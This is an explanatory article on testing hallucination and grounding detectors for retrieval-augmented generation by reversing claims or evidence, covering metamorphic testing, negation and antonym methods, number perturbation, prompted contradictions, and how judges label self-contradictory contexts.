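# Testing hallucination and grounding detectors with reversed claims and contradictory evidence

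## Grounding detectors and the idea of a reversed test case

Many applications give a language model a text and ask for an answer based on it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, a search step fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them. The answer may still include statements that the documents do not support. A grounding detector, or detector for short, checks for such statements. It takes a statement, the *claim*, and the text that the claim is supposed to rest on, the *evidence* (or context), and decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

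Measuring a detector's mistakes requires test cases with known answers, and reversal is one way to create them. A tester takes a claim that its evidence supports, rewrites the claim or the evidence so that the two cannot both be true, and checks whether the detector's verdict changes. For example, given the evidence "In the 2024 trial, the drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60", a detector should accept the claim "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60" and reject the claim "The drug did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60".

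### What a detector receives and returns

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that runs many detectors through one interface, and its format is fairly typical. The input is a context, a user's question and a model's answer. The output is a score between 0 and 1, a label with two or three possible values, and sometimes supporting detail such as highlighted passages. Other detectors work on single claims, so a separate step first splits a long answer into statements that each express one fact.

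Some detectors are natural language inference (NLI) models, which label whether one text entails, contradicts, or is neutral towards another. When the first text is the evidence and the second is the claim, the label serves as a grounding verdict. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use such a model to give each retrieved passage one probability of supporting the claim and another of contradicting it. *HalluScan* (2026) points out that bad splitting or retrieval will spoil the result however good the model is.

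A *judge* is a language model prompted to give the verdict. It can detect subtler problems than a simple classifier and give reasons, but it costs more to run and can also hallucinate.

Uncertainty scores instead measure how unsure the generating model was, using either the probabilities it assigned to its own words or the disagreement among several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy, a well-known version, first groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that two wordings of one answer do not count as disagreement. Uncertainty scores are weak at catching confident errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 14 recent hallucination methods in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* and found that the detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident wrong ones.

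Probes are small classifiers, often linear, trained on a language model's internal activations. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) notes that probes pick up information the model contains but does not necessarily use. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reviews work that applies linear probes to single claims and even to single named entities.

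Parchiev and colleagues compared these approaches on Qwen3-4B's answers to questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing would get 50%. A judge they trained for the task reached 87.0%. The best probe reached 78.4%, and a fine-tuned classifier with earlier NLI training reached 77.7%. The best single uncertainty score, which needs no labelled data, reached 67.4%.

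These were ordinary answers, not reversed ones, and reversed cases suit some detectors better than others. NLI models and judges need only the two texts. An uncertainty score measures how unsure a model is as it generates text, but a reversed claim usually comes from a tester or another model. A tester can still run the claim through a stand-in model and read off the probabilities, but these may have little to do with the original generator's uncertainty. Parchiev and colleagues left uncertainty scores out of another of their comparisons for that reason.

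### Supported, contradicted, not addressed

Evidence can stand in three relations to a claim:

- *Supported*: the evidence implies the claim.
- *Contradicted*: the evidence implies that the claim is false.
- *Not addressed*: the evidence settles neither.

The trial sentence supports "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60" and contradicts "The drug did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60." It does not address "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients under 40" because it contains nothing about younger patients.

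*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) defines the same relations and illustrates them with a news item about Apple shares reaching a record high after strong international sales. A claim that the shares fell sharply would contradict the item. A claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets drove the rise would go beyond the item, and a reader would need outside knowledge to check it.

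The line between contradicted and not addressed is less clear than the definitions suggest. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *FEVER* while building a dataset of 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. One claim was "Shakira is Canadian", and the evidence described her as a Colombian singer. Because a person can hold two citizenships, the researchers advised the label "not enough information" unless the evidence was more explicit, such as a sentence saying that Canada had refused her citizenship. Many readers would instead call the original evidence a contradiction.

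Many detectors avoid this distinction by giving only two verdicts, grounded and *ungrounded*, where ungrounded covers both contradicted and not addressed. Bergeron and colleagues trained their detector this way. The document supported half of their synthetic claims, a quarter contradicted it, and a quarter went beyond it. They labeled the last two groups "hallucinated". This is a sensible simplification for someone who only wants to block unsupported claims, but it loses information in a reversal test. If a detector answers "ungrounded" to the claim that the drug did not lower blood pressure, the verdict is correct whether the detector found the conflict or only failed to find a matching sentence.

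The vocabulary varies between papers. Bergeron and colleagues call contradicted claims "intrinsic" hallucinations and unaddressed ones "extrinsic". *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) uses "intrinsic" for conflicts with the model's internal knowledge and "extrinsic" for any departure from the supplied documents. Jenkins and Cardei use "ungrounded" only for claims that the evidence does not address. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking what each label covers.

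All three relations are separate from whether the claim is true. If the 2024 trial was badly run and the drug does nothing, the claim is false, but the evidence still supports it. If the drug also works in patients under 40, the claim that it does is true, but the evidence still does not address it. A true claim can also contradict its evidence if the evidence is wrong. Researchers have used "hallucination" for both unfaithfulness to a source and factual error, which blurs this distinction. A grounding detector checks only how a claim relates to its source, so a test has to score it on that relation.

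### Two ways to reverse a case, and the rule behind them

A tester can produce a contradiction by reversing the claim and keeping the evidence, or by reversing the evidence and keeping the claim. Reversing both restores agreement:

| Evidence: in the 2024 trial, the drug... | Claim: the drug... | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| lowered blood pressure in patients over 60 | lowered blood pressure in patients over 60 | supported |
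| lowered blood pressure in patients over 60 | did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60 | contradicted |
| did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60 | lowered blood pressure in patients over 60 | contradicted |
| did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60 | did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60 | supported |

The last row matters because a detector that rejects every claim containing "not" would get the second row right and the fourth row wrong.

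The expected change of verdict is an example of a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that says how a system's output should change when its input changes in a known way. The idea comes from software engineering, where Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered programs whose output nobody can practically check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points, x and y, in a network whose links run both ways. On a large network, a tester cannot easily tell whether the reported distance is right. But the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester swaps the two points and runs the program again. If the distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the correct distance is still unknown. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) gives the standard terms for the two inputs, calling the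 original the *source test case* and the altered one the *follow-up test case*.

For a detector the rule is short. Write D(e, c) for the verdict on claim c given evidence e, and r for a reversal. If e supports c, then a correct detector gives:

- D(e, c) = supported
- D(e, r(c)) = contradicted
- D(r(e), c) = contradicted

For a binary detector, "grounded" replaces "supported" and "ungrounded" replaces "contradicted".

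A weaker form of the rule works even when the original label is unknown. If a detector finds that the same evidence supports both a claim and its reversal, at least one verdict is wrong, unless the evidence contradicts itself. Two "ungrounded" verdicts don't show whether the detector made an error, because the evidence may address neither version.

Some researchers use this logic to find hallucinations in answers rather than to test detectors. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025), a language model answers a question, rewrites its answer as synonymous and negated versions, and then checks each version separately. If the answer was right, the negated versions should fail. Sok and colleagues adapted the method to RAG by checking each version against the retrieved documents. For a negated claim, the checking model's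 reply adds 1 to the hallucination score if it is "Yes", 0.5 if it is "Not sure" and 0 if it is "No". Both methods assume that the checker is right, because a surprising verdict could otherwise come from an error in either the answer or the checker. A test of a detector has the same ambiguity and resolves it by assuming that the original pair is correct.

### Where the label comes from

The rule is attractive in practice because it produces labels with little work. Thorne and colleagues needed a team of 50 people for FEVER, and they advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes labelling each claim. A tester who already has a supported pair can reverse it and label the result "contradicted" without anyone rereading the evidence.

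Expectations derived this way can be accurate. In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) applied metamorphic testing to whole RAG systems by altering the documents and checking whether the answer responded as it should. For instance, an updated fact should change the answer, but irrelevant noise should not. When checked against known correct answers, their rules identified faults with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.927 to 1.000. The best metric from RAGAS, a widely used set of automatic RAG evaluations, reached 0.570.

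But the label is correct only if the reversed claim contradicts the evidence. Suppose someone asks for the opposite of the drug claim and gets "The drug raised blood pressure in patients under 60". The trial sentence has no bearing on that claim, so a three-way detector that answers "not addressed" is right, but the test records an error. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls this the perennial weakness of metamorphic testing, because people guess the relations, mine them from data or crowd-source them, and so can't be sure they are valid. One remedy comes from work on machine-learning models of physical systems. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) separately measures whether the output clearly breaks the relation and whether the test case lies within the domain where the relation holds, and attributes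 the failure to the model only when both are true. The equivalent for reversed claims is to confirm that the evidence contradicts the claim before counting the detector's verdict.

*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) offers some evidence of how often reversals fail. The researchers had GPT-4o insert a single "not" into statements from three hallucination datasets and assign the opposite label. Three further runs of GPT-4o then checked the negation and the new label, and a statement passed only if all three agreed. The final dataset kept 1,950 of the 6,257 rewritten statements, but this overstates the failures because the researchers also removed statements to balance the labels. In the two subsets they did not balance, 288 of 400 statements survived. More than a quarter therefore failed this strict check, even though the instructions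 were written specifically to make the label flip.

### Origins in fact verification and contrastive data

FEVER already included negated claims in 2018. Annotators altered facts from Wikipedia in six ways, including negation, paraphrasing and swapping one entity for another. In a separate round, annotators labeled each claim by comparing it with Wikipedia, without seeing the sentence it came from, so the type of alteration did not determine the label.

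The crossed design in the table above appeared a year later in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019). The researchers wanted a test that a classifier could not pass by reading the claim alone. For each FEVER pair of claim and evidence, they wrote by hand a second pair that expressed a conflicting fact, then matched each claim with each piece of evidence to make four pairs. Every claim therefore appeared once with evidence for it and once with evidence against it. Two people relabelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases.

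Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used the same two routes for NLI. Crowd workers edited only the second text in one task and only the first in another, making no unnecessary changes. Other workers then checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. BERT, a standard language model of the time, lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy when trained on the original pairs and tested on pairs with an edited first text.

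Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended the practice for general use. A contrast set is a group of small edits to one test example, most of which change the correct label, and a model counts as consistent only if it gets every example in the set right. They wanted experts to write the edits, and argued that automating them is hard because a program that can reliably change the correct label usually needs to be able to do the task already. This is a reasonable objection to reversals written by language models, which may share the weaknesses of the detectors under test.

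VitaminC is the main resource for evidence-side reversal. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built it largely from real Wikipedia edits in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. Each edit that changes a fact yields two nearly identical sentences, and annotators wrote claims that one sentence supports and, where possible, the other refutes. A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict on only 56% of these contrastive cases, and adding VitaminC examples to its training raised the figure to 86%.

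The dataset is still in use. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) takes 5,227 pairs from the dataset's test data in which the claim stays the same and the label changes only because a number in the evidence changed. Jenkins and Cardei show how small the change can be with the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. A version of the Wikipedia paragraph that gives 40,625 cases supports the claim, and a version that gives 40,627 contradicts it.

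## How reversed claims are written

Methods for reversing a claim range from inserting "not" by a fixed rule to asking a language model for any sentence that contradicts the claim or its source document. Less constrained methods produce more varied wording, but give the tester less control over whether the evidence contradicts the reversed claim.

The table shows each method applied to the claim "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60". The outputs are illustrative and do not come from particular tools.

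| Method | Possible output | Relation to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" by rule | The drug did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60 | contradicted |
| Swap the direction of the effect | The drug raised blood pressure in patients over 60 | contradicted |
| Replace a salient word (here "pressure") | The drug lowered blood sugar in patients over 60 | not addressed |
| Change a number | The drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 80 | supported or not addressed, depending on the reading |
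| Prompt a model for a contradiction | The drug raised blood pressure in patients over 60 and caused dizziness | contradicted, with an added side effect |
| Prompt a model for an unverifiable claim | The drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60 by relaxing their arteries | not addressed |
| Keep the claim and attach another document | The original claim, beside a study of a different drug | not addressed |
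| Write the opposite of a trial record | The drug significantly increased blood pressure compared with placebo | contradicted, if the record shows a significant decrease |

### Inserting "not" by rule

A claim can be reversed by adding or removing a negation, which requires only the sentence and a grammatical analysis of it. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes an open-source tool called Negate that works this way. A parser labels each word's part of speech and finds the root verb, usually the main verb of the sentence. If the sentence already has a negation, the tool removes it, so "I have never been to Paris" becomes "I have been to Paris". Otherwise it adds one. If the verb has an auxiliary, the tool adds only "not", as in "will not be". For a full verb without an auxiliary, it also adds a matching form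 of "do", so "lowered" becomes "did not lower".

The tool fails on sentences that don't fit its expected structure, and it can handle contractions incorrectly. In "She's determined", the "'s" could stand for "is" or "has", and choosing the wrong one changes more than the negation. Deleting "not" from "I have not yet been there" leaves a stray "yet".

Most ordinary sentences fit such rules. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) used a similar set of grammatical patterns, and only 31 of 930 sentences sampled from Wikipedia matched none of them. But a match doesn't guarantee the intended meaning. "All the patients did not improve" can mean that none of them improved or that some did not. These readings differ in the *scope* of the negation, the part of the sentence it applies to.

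*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negates benchmark questions by rule. The researchers drop questions with unclear scope or unsupported structure, then check the remaining negations for grammar, ambiguity and scope. This gives cleaner cases, but the sentences are probably simpler than those a detector would process in use.

Rules can also put the negation somewhere other than the verb. *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (2024) uses six rules to blank out part of a sentence, which a language model then fills in. The rules target verbs, determiners, subjects and objects, adverbs, adjectives, and prepositions. Changing the determiner in the drug claim could give "No drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60", which the trial sentence still contradicts. Changing "in" to "except in" would deny the effect in patients over 60 but also imply that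 the drug worked in everyone else, which the trial sentence neither supports nor contradicts.

### Swapping an antonym or the direction of an effect

One way to reverse a claim is to replace one word with its opposite, for example "lowered" with "raised". The sentence keeps its length and grammar, and it has no "not" to signal the reversal.

Changing "the drug lowered blood pressure" to "the drug raised blood pressure" makes a stronger claim than "the drug did not lower blood pressure." Logicians call "lowered" and "raised" *contraries* because they cannot both be true, but both would be false if the drug had no effect. "Lowered" and "did not lower" are *contradictories*, so exactly one of them is true. A contrary is enough for a grounding test if the evidence supports the original claim, since a sentence reporting that blood pressure fell rules out the claim that it rose.

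The main difficulty is finding a word's opposite. In *COVID-Fact*, Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021) considered taking antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, but many words, especially nouns, had no suitable antonym there. Replacing words without regard to context could also make a sentence ungrammatical. They argued that opposites depend on the field, and that changing "humans" to "mice" reverses a claim in a clinical trial report. However, evidence about humans often doesn't address mice.

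Datasets of antonym swaps also tend to contain other changes. Anschütz and colleagues reused a collection of Wikipedia claims paired with false versions, many of them made by negation or an antonym. Some false versions had further alterations, so the researchers kept only pairs with similar lengths and a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.55. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. "The drug raised blood pressure in patients over 60" and the original share eight of the ten distinct words across both, so the pair scores 0.8. The blood sugar claim in the table also scores 0.8, so the filter limits the amount of editing but doesn't check the meaning.

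### Replacing the most salient word

COVID-Fact was an early attempt to automate the whole process. Saakyan and colleagues started with 1,407 true claims, taken from a moderated Reddit forum where every post had to link to a source. They then generated false versions in four steps:

1. They trained BERT to predict whether scientific claims were supported or refuted, and used its attention scores, the weights it gave to each word, to pick out the important words in a claim.
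2. They hid an important word and had RoBERTa, a related model adapted to coronavirus research papers, suggest replacements. This gave 10 to 30 candidates per claim.
3. An NLI model scored how strongly each candidate contradicted the original claim, from 0 to 1.
4. They kept up to three of the highest-scoring candidates above a threshold of 0.9.

For example, "Oxford vaccine triggers immune response" became "Oxford vaccine inhibits immune response". The researchers did no further work on the evidence because they assumed that sentences supporting the original claim would refute the reversed one.

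In a test of the first step, crowd workers chose the word in each claim that would reverse its meaning if replaced. The three words with the highest attention scores included 68% of the workers' choices, compared with 54% for a standard keyword extractor. This is reasonable for claims that average 14 words, but the method still often missed the word a person would have changed.

The researchers kept candidates scoring above 0.9, which gave them 4,042 false claims. Crowd workers judged 76% of the candidates above this threshold to be real contradictions, so by the researchers' own estimate about a quarter of the claims did not contradict the original. A threshold of 0.995 would have raised the share of real contradictions to 93% but left far fewer claims.

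The method could change only one word or expression at a time. Current language models can rewrite the whole sentence, so this pipeline is mostly of historical interest, but newer datasets still generate claims and then filter them.

### Changing a number

A wrong figure is easy to produce and can be hard to notice. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, took claims from fact-checking sites, located the numbers automatically and altered them in six ways:

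| Change | Original | Version that stays true | Version labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write it in words | 12 | twelve | fifteen |
| Approximate it | 1,025 dollars | about 1000 dollars | about 1200 dollars |
| Give a range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent |
| Substitute a random number | 100,000 | none | 423,823 |
| Add a minus sign | 4% | none | -4% |
| Hide the digits | 100,000 | none | ###### |

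The versions that stay true are a useful control. A detector that rejects any number written differently from the evidence would correctly reject "fifteen" but also wrongly reject "twelve". Aarnes and Setty checked the altered claims by hand and removed invalid ones. They changed true claims to false but not the reverse, because correcting the number in a false claim might leave other errors.

Hiding a claim's digits is a questionable way to reverse it. A claim that revenue was "######" dollars gives no figure for the evidence to contradict, so "not addressed" seems a better label than "false". The models Aarnes and Setty tested often treated the symbols as a placeholder and accepted the claim. Without worked examples in the prompt, none of the main models labelled more than 26% of these claims false. I would not count these results as a failure to detect contradictions.

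Changing a number doesn't always make a claim contradict the evidence. The only number in the drug claim is an age limit. "Over 80" describes a smaller group within the patients in the trial sentence, and "over 40" adds patients the trial sentence doesn't cover, so neither change produces a contradiction. If the evidence had reported a fall of exactly 12 points, a claim of 21 points would contradict it.

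### Prompting a language model

A language model given a claim, instructions and perhaps a few examples can return any sentence, so the result depends heavily on the instructions. Seo and colleagues asked the model to add a single "not", which left little room for variation, but most prompts are much looser.

Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SciClaimHunt*, built a dataset of about 109,000 pairs of scientific claims and research papers. To get reversed claims, they gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model a supported claim and eight examples, asked for "strong negations that are surely false", and suggested changing the results or the methodology. This wording focuses more on whether a claim is false than on whether the paper contradicts it, and the paper may not address a claim with a different methodology at all.

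They also changed numbers, replaced named entities, and paired true claims with different papers, and they labelled all the resulting cases "refuted". Under the three-way scheme, this label is usually wrong for mismatched papers, because an unrelated paper is unlikely to contain evidence about the claim. A detector could also identify many of these mismatched cases from the change of topic alone.

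One example in the paper is labeled "refuted" even though its evidence does not address the claim. The claim is that AdaBERT, a language model, performs worse than what it is compared with and runs 12.7 to 29.3 times slower. The evidence is about classifying pairs of words and does not mention AdaBERT.

Bergeron and colleagues avoided this confusion in HalluGuard by using two separate prompts, both of which gave Llama 3.3 70B a document rather than an existing claim. They used one prompt to request a fluent claim that contradicted the document and that a reader could recognise as incorrect "upon a quick read". They used the other to request a plausible claim that a reader could not check without outside knowledge. Keeping the two labels separate lets researchers test whether a detector can distinguish the two kinds of claim.

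The prompts still have drawbacks. The model starts from a document, so there is no original claim to pair with the false one. The instruction about a quick read also favours obvious contradictions. In the Apple example, the claim that the shares fell also includes a drop in the company's value to below $600 billion and results that missed forecasts. The document contradicts all three details, so a detector needs to catch only one. The prompt for unverifiable claims requires plausible claims instead, so the two groups may differ in difficulty as well as in their relation to the evidence.

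A second model, Qwen3-32B, then classified each claim as "grounded" or "hallucinated", and the researchers dropped the 3,004 of 86,024 cases where its label differed from the intended one. This check would not have caught an unverifiable claim written in response to the prompt for a contradiction, because both kinds count as "hallucinated".

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) relied less on the prompt to determine whether an article contradicted a claim. They had GPT-4o-mini write two claims for each of a million biomedical articles, one that the article might support and one that it might refute. A search system then found the ten most relevant articles for each claim, and a panel of language models voted on how each article related to it. This could reveal contradictions that GPT-4o-mini had not been asked to write. For example, one claim, written to match its source article,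 was that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss in liver transplants more than an alternative does, but a different article reported the lowest blood loss with the alternative.

The final dataset has 1.5 million pairs, of which 25.3% are contradictions and 36.4% are neutral. In a sample of 100 pairs, the panel agreed with a human consensus on 87 when the labels were grouped into support, neutral and contradiction. This approach takes much more work than assuming that the generated claim follows the prompt, but it labels the claim against the evidence that the detector will receive.

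Loose prompts also affect how claims are worded. The first drafts for *CaseFacts* (2026), a dataset of legal claims, were so long and full of conditions that the researchers needed a second prompt to simplify them.

### Comparing inserted "not" with generated contradictions

*On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies* (Catalán Gris and Gerdes, 2026) compares prompted and rule-based reversals of the same 235 true statements, taken from 11 articles in the linguistics journal *Glossa*. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a contradiction of every statement without using words such as "no" or "not". The researchers reviewed these by hand and settled on one false version per statement. They then made a second set with Negate, a rule-based tool, and had to correct only seven.

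One original statement was that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, take a subject in the absolutive case. The simple negation was that intransitive verbs do not take such a subject. The generated contradiction, a contrary of the original, was that they all take a subject in the ergative case.

The researchers deliberately accepted contraries, because strict negations of linguistic generalisations often sound trivial or unnatural. But it wasn't always clear what the contrary should be. For example, one statement was that certain Basque verbs usually occur with the auxiliary *edun*. Substituting *izan*, the other main auxiliary, doesn't fully reverse the claim, because the two are complementary parts of one system and not exact opposites. Hedged statements were also difficult to reverse, since a claim that something "may" happen is hard to contradict.

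GPT-5.2 then judged whether each statement was true, without seeing the article it came from. This makes the experiment a test of the model's knowledge, so its scores say little about grounding detectors, but the comparison between the two kinds of reversal is still useful:

| False versions | False statements rejected | True statements accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negations | 89.0% | 51.5% | 70.2% |
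| Generated contradictions | 92.3% | 52.0% | 72.1% |

The researchers had banned "not" from the generated versions because they expected it to make the task too easy. The model instead did slightly worse on the simple negations, but they did not test whether the difference was significant. GPT-5.2 also rejected about 48% of the true statements. Much of its success on false statements may therefore reflect a general bias against answering "true", which a test using only reversed claims would not have revealed.

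Catalán Gris and Gerdes also tested whether wording alone revealed which statements were false. Simple classifiers trained on 88 statements reached at most 51.2% accuracy, close to guessing. But this sample had equal numbers of true and false statements with negative words, so spotting "not" could not have helped the classifiers. The result does not show that classifiers would do as poorly on the simple negations, where nearly every false statement would contain a negative word.

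The order of the statements also affected accuracy. When GPT-5.2 had to choose the more accurate of two statements, one true and the other a generated contradiction of it, it was right 80.9% of the time when the true statement came first and 78.3% when it came second. For simple negations, the figures were 77.0% and 73.2%. Choosing between two statements is easier than judging one alone, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.

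### Writing reversals from structured records

Some reversed claims can be written from structured records instead of existing sentences. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) used Evidence Inference, a dataset of clinical trial results. Each record gives an intervention, what the trial compared it with, an outcome, and whether the outcome significantly increased, significantly decreased or showed no significant difference.

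Every significant result produces two claims. If a trial found that vitamin A increased serum iron, the true claim is "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo", and the false one replaces "increases" with "decreases". The method gave 6,962 claims of each kind. Tayebi Arasteh needed matched claims to study how language models represent truth separately from writing style, but the same design suits a grounding test if the tester keeps each claim with its trial.

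The main advantage is that the label comes from the recorded direction, so the tester doesn't have to work out the scope of a negation or rely on a language model to write the opposite claim. The two claims also have the same length and structure, and neither includes "not". If the record is wrong, however, both labels will be wrong.

When trials disagree, a claim that is true according to one may be the false version of a claim from another. Tayebi Arasteh removed such claims from both the true and false sets, which was necessary because the claims were presented without their trials. In a grounding test, the trial would serve as the evidence, so the same claim could correctly be supported by one trial and contradicted by another.

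The method does not work for trials that found no significant difference. Such a result has no single opposite, because a difference could go in either direction, and it may only mean that the trial was too small to detect an effect. Tayebi Arasteh labelled the 5,746 claims from these trials "uncertain". The records also have no separate field for the patients, so a claim about the blood pressure drug could omit "in patients over 60" and become broader than the trial sentence supports.

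Most documents have no such records. Some clinical trials have them, as do artificial benchmarks whose creators generated the text from a database or program, but news articles, company documents and ordinary web pages rarely do. A tester could have a language model extract the records, but any mistakes it made would carry over into the labels.

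## How contradictory evidence is built and placed in the context

A tester can also leave the claim unchanged and add passages that contradict it to the evidence, either replacing the supporting passages or appearing beside them. *Negative context augmentation* is a descriptive name for this method, not an established term. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (2026) uses "context augmentation" for inserting extra content into a model's input to help the model use what it reads. The meaning of "negative" varies more between papers. In *Dense and Aligned Captions (DAC) Promote Compositional Reasoning in VL Models* (2023), "negative text augmentation" means giving an image deliberately wrong captions. The "negative contexts" in *Data Augmentation by Concatenation for Low-Resource Translation* (2021) are unrelated words that a translation model must learn to ignore,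 whereas a grounding test needs passages that contradict the claim.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a claim that its evidence supports.
2. Write a passage that contradicts the claim.
3. Put the passage into the context, either replacing the supporting evidence or alongside it.
4. Assign the expected verdict by comparing the claim with the whole context.

For the drug claim, the new passage could be "In the 2024 trial, the drug did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60". It describes the same trial and patients as the original passage, because a passage about a different trial could be true alongside the original. The claim stays the same, so its wording can't reveal which verdict is correct.

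Replacement is harder in long documents. A trial report may give its main finding in the abstract, the results and the conclusion. If the tester reverses the finding in only one of these places, the others still support the claim, and the context contradicts itself.

### Four conditions

A full test presents the same claim with four contexts:

| Condition | Context | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
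| Original evidence | In the 2024 trial, the drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60. | supported |
| Reversed evidence in its place | In the 2024 trial, the drug did not lower blood pressure in patients over 60. | contradicted |
| Both together | Both sentences above | depends on the labelling rule |
| Neither | The 2024 trial measured blood pressure at every visit. | not addressed |

The last context stays on the topic of the trial, so a detector can't reach the correct verdict just by flagging a change of subject.

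Each condition exposes different shortcuts. The next table gives the verdicts of four imaginary detectors on the drug claim:

| A detector that... | Original | Reversed | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches words and ignores "not" | supported | supported | supported | not addressed |
| looks only for a supporting sentence | supported | not addressed | supported | not addressed |
| relies on stored knowledge that the drug works | supported | supported | supported | supported |
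| reads only the first passage | supported | contradicted | depends on the order | not addressed |

A detector that looks only for support makes one clear mistake here, on the reversed evidence. If the verdict were two-way, its answer there would count as correct, and only the context with both sentences could show that the detector never looks for contradictions.

The "neither" condition can be difficult too. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a judge that looks for conflicts between new passages and stored ones. On pairs from FEVER, the judge wrongly reported a conflict in 30.7% of those labelled "not enough info" and 11.3% of those where the evidence supported the claim.

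*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses "refute" both for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that have no support after a thorough search. This may be reasonable for claims about scientific consensus, since a real consensus should leave traces in the literature. In a reversal test, however, it would give reversed evidence and no evidence the same label.

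Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, used a similar design to study how language models write answers. They took 20 topics with 20 sentences each and made four contexts per topic: all factual, all false, factual sentences first, and false sentences first. They made sentences false by swapping the names of people or places, and measured how much of each model's answer followed from its context. When all the sentences were false, this share fell for all six models, from 76.3% to 65.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 72.1% to 69.4% for GPT-4o. These figures are for generated answers, not verdicts, but they give some reason to expect a judge's stored knowledge to interfere when the evidence is false.

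### When the context contradicts itself

When the context contains both trial sentences, it implies that the drug claim is true and also that it is false, so it meets the definitions of both "supported" and "contradicted". The tester has to choose a labelling rule before running the detector, because otherwise almost any verdict could count as correct.

Some systems have a separate verdict for claims with evidence on both sides. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program checks the judge's reply and requires the verdict "conflicting evidence" whenever the judge has found passages on both sides. On datasets without that label, the verdict counts as "not enough information". The annotation instructions for *VeriTrail* (2025) were narrower, allowing "conflicting" only if annotators had evidence on both sides and could not tell which was correct.

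Other researchers use three labels and have to fit conflicting evidence into one of them. In *CHECKWHY*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2024) created some "not enough info" cases by mixing supporting and refuting evidence and others by deleting some of the evidence, so the same label covers both conflicting and insufficient evidence. *CoVer* (2026) also uses three labels, but it aims to resolve conflicts by separating evidence from noise. A detector has no basis for doing this if nothing in the context shows which trial sentence is reliable.

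A rule can also be hidden in a scoring formula. The detector in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) splits a document into overlapping chunks and runs an NLI model on each one. The score for a claim is:

score = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

The two probabilities can come from different chunks, so both can be high and a tiny difference between them can decide the verdict. Suppose the original trial sentence gives an entailment probability of 0.98 and the reversed one gives a contradiction probability of 0.97. The claim scores 0.01. If the probabilities were swapped, it would score −0.01, and any score of zero or below gives the whole answer the worst possible rating.

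Some detectors do not check whether the context contradicts itself. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (2025) reports this limitation in its method, so a contradictory context could go unnoticed.

In one test from *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) joined supporting and refuting sources from VitaminC to make 100 conflicting cases. The prompt described the verdict "conflicting" in detail, told the judge not to pick a side in such cases, and gave three worked examples. Four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, still picked a side in 24% to 38% of cases.

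The wording of the rule made a large difference. On 150 conflicting claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, the same four judges picked a side in 21% to 48% of cases with the detailed prompt and 59% to 64% with a prompt that only named the four verdicts. An older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked a side 84% of the time when "conflicting" was not an option, although it could have answered that there was not enough evidence.

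A judge that picks a side may still have detected the other passage. In a separate query, Xu showed the judges the same AVeriTeC evidence and asked whether it included material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra identified material on both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Because the separate question prompted the judges to look for a conflict, they may not have used this information in their original verdicts.

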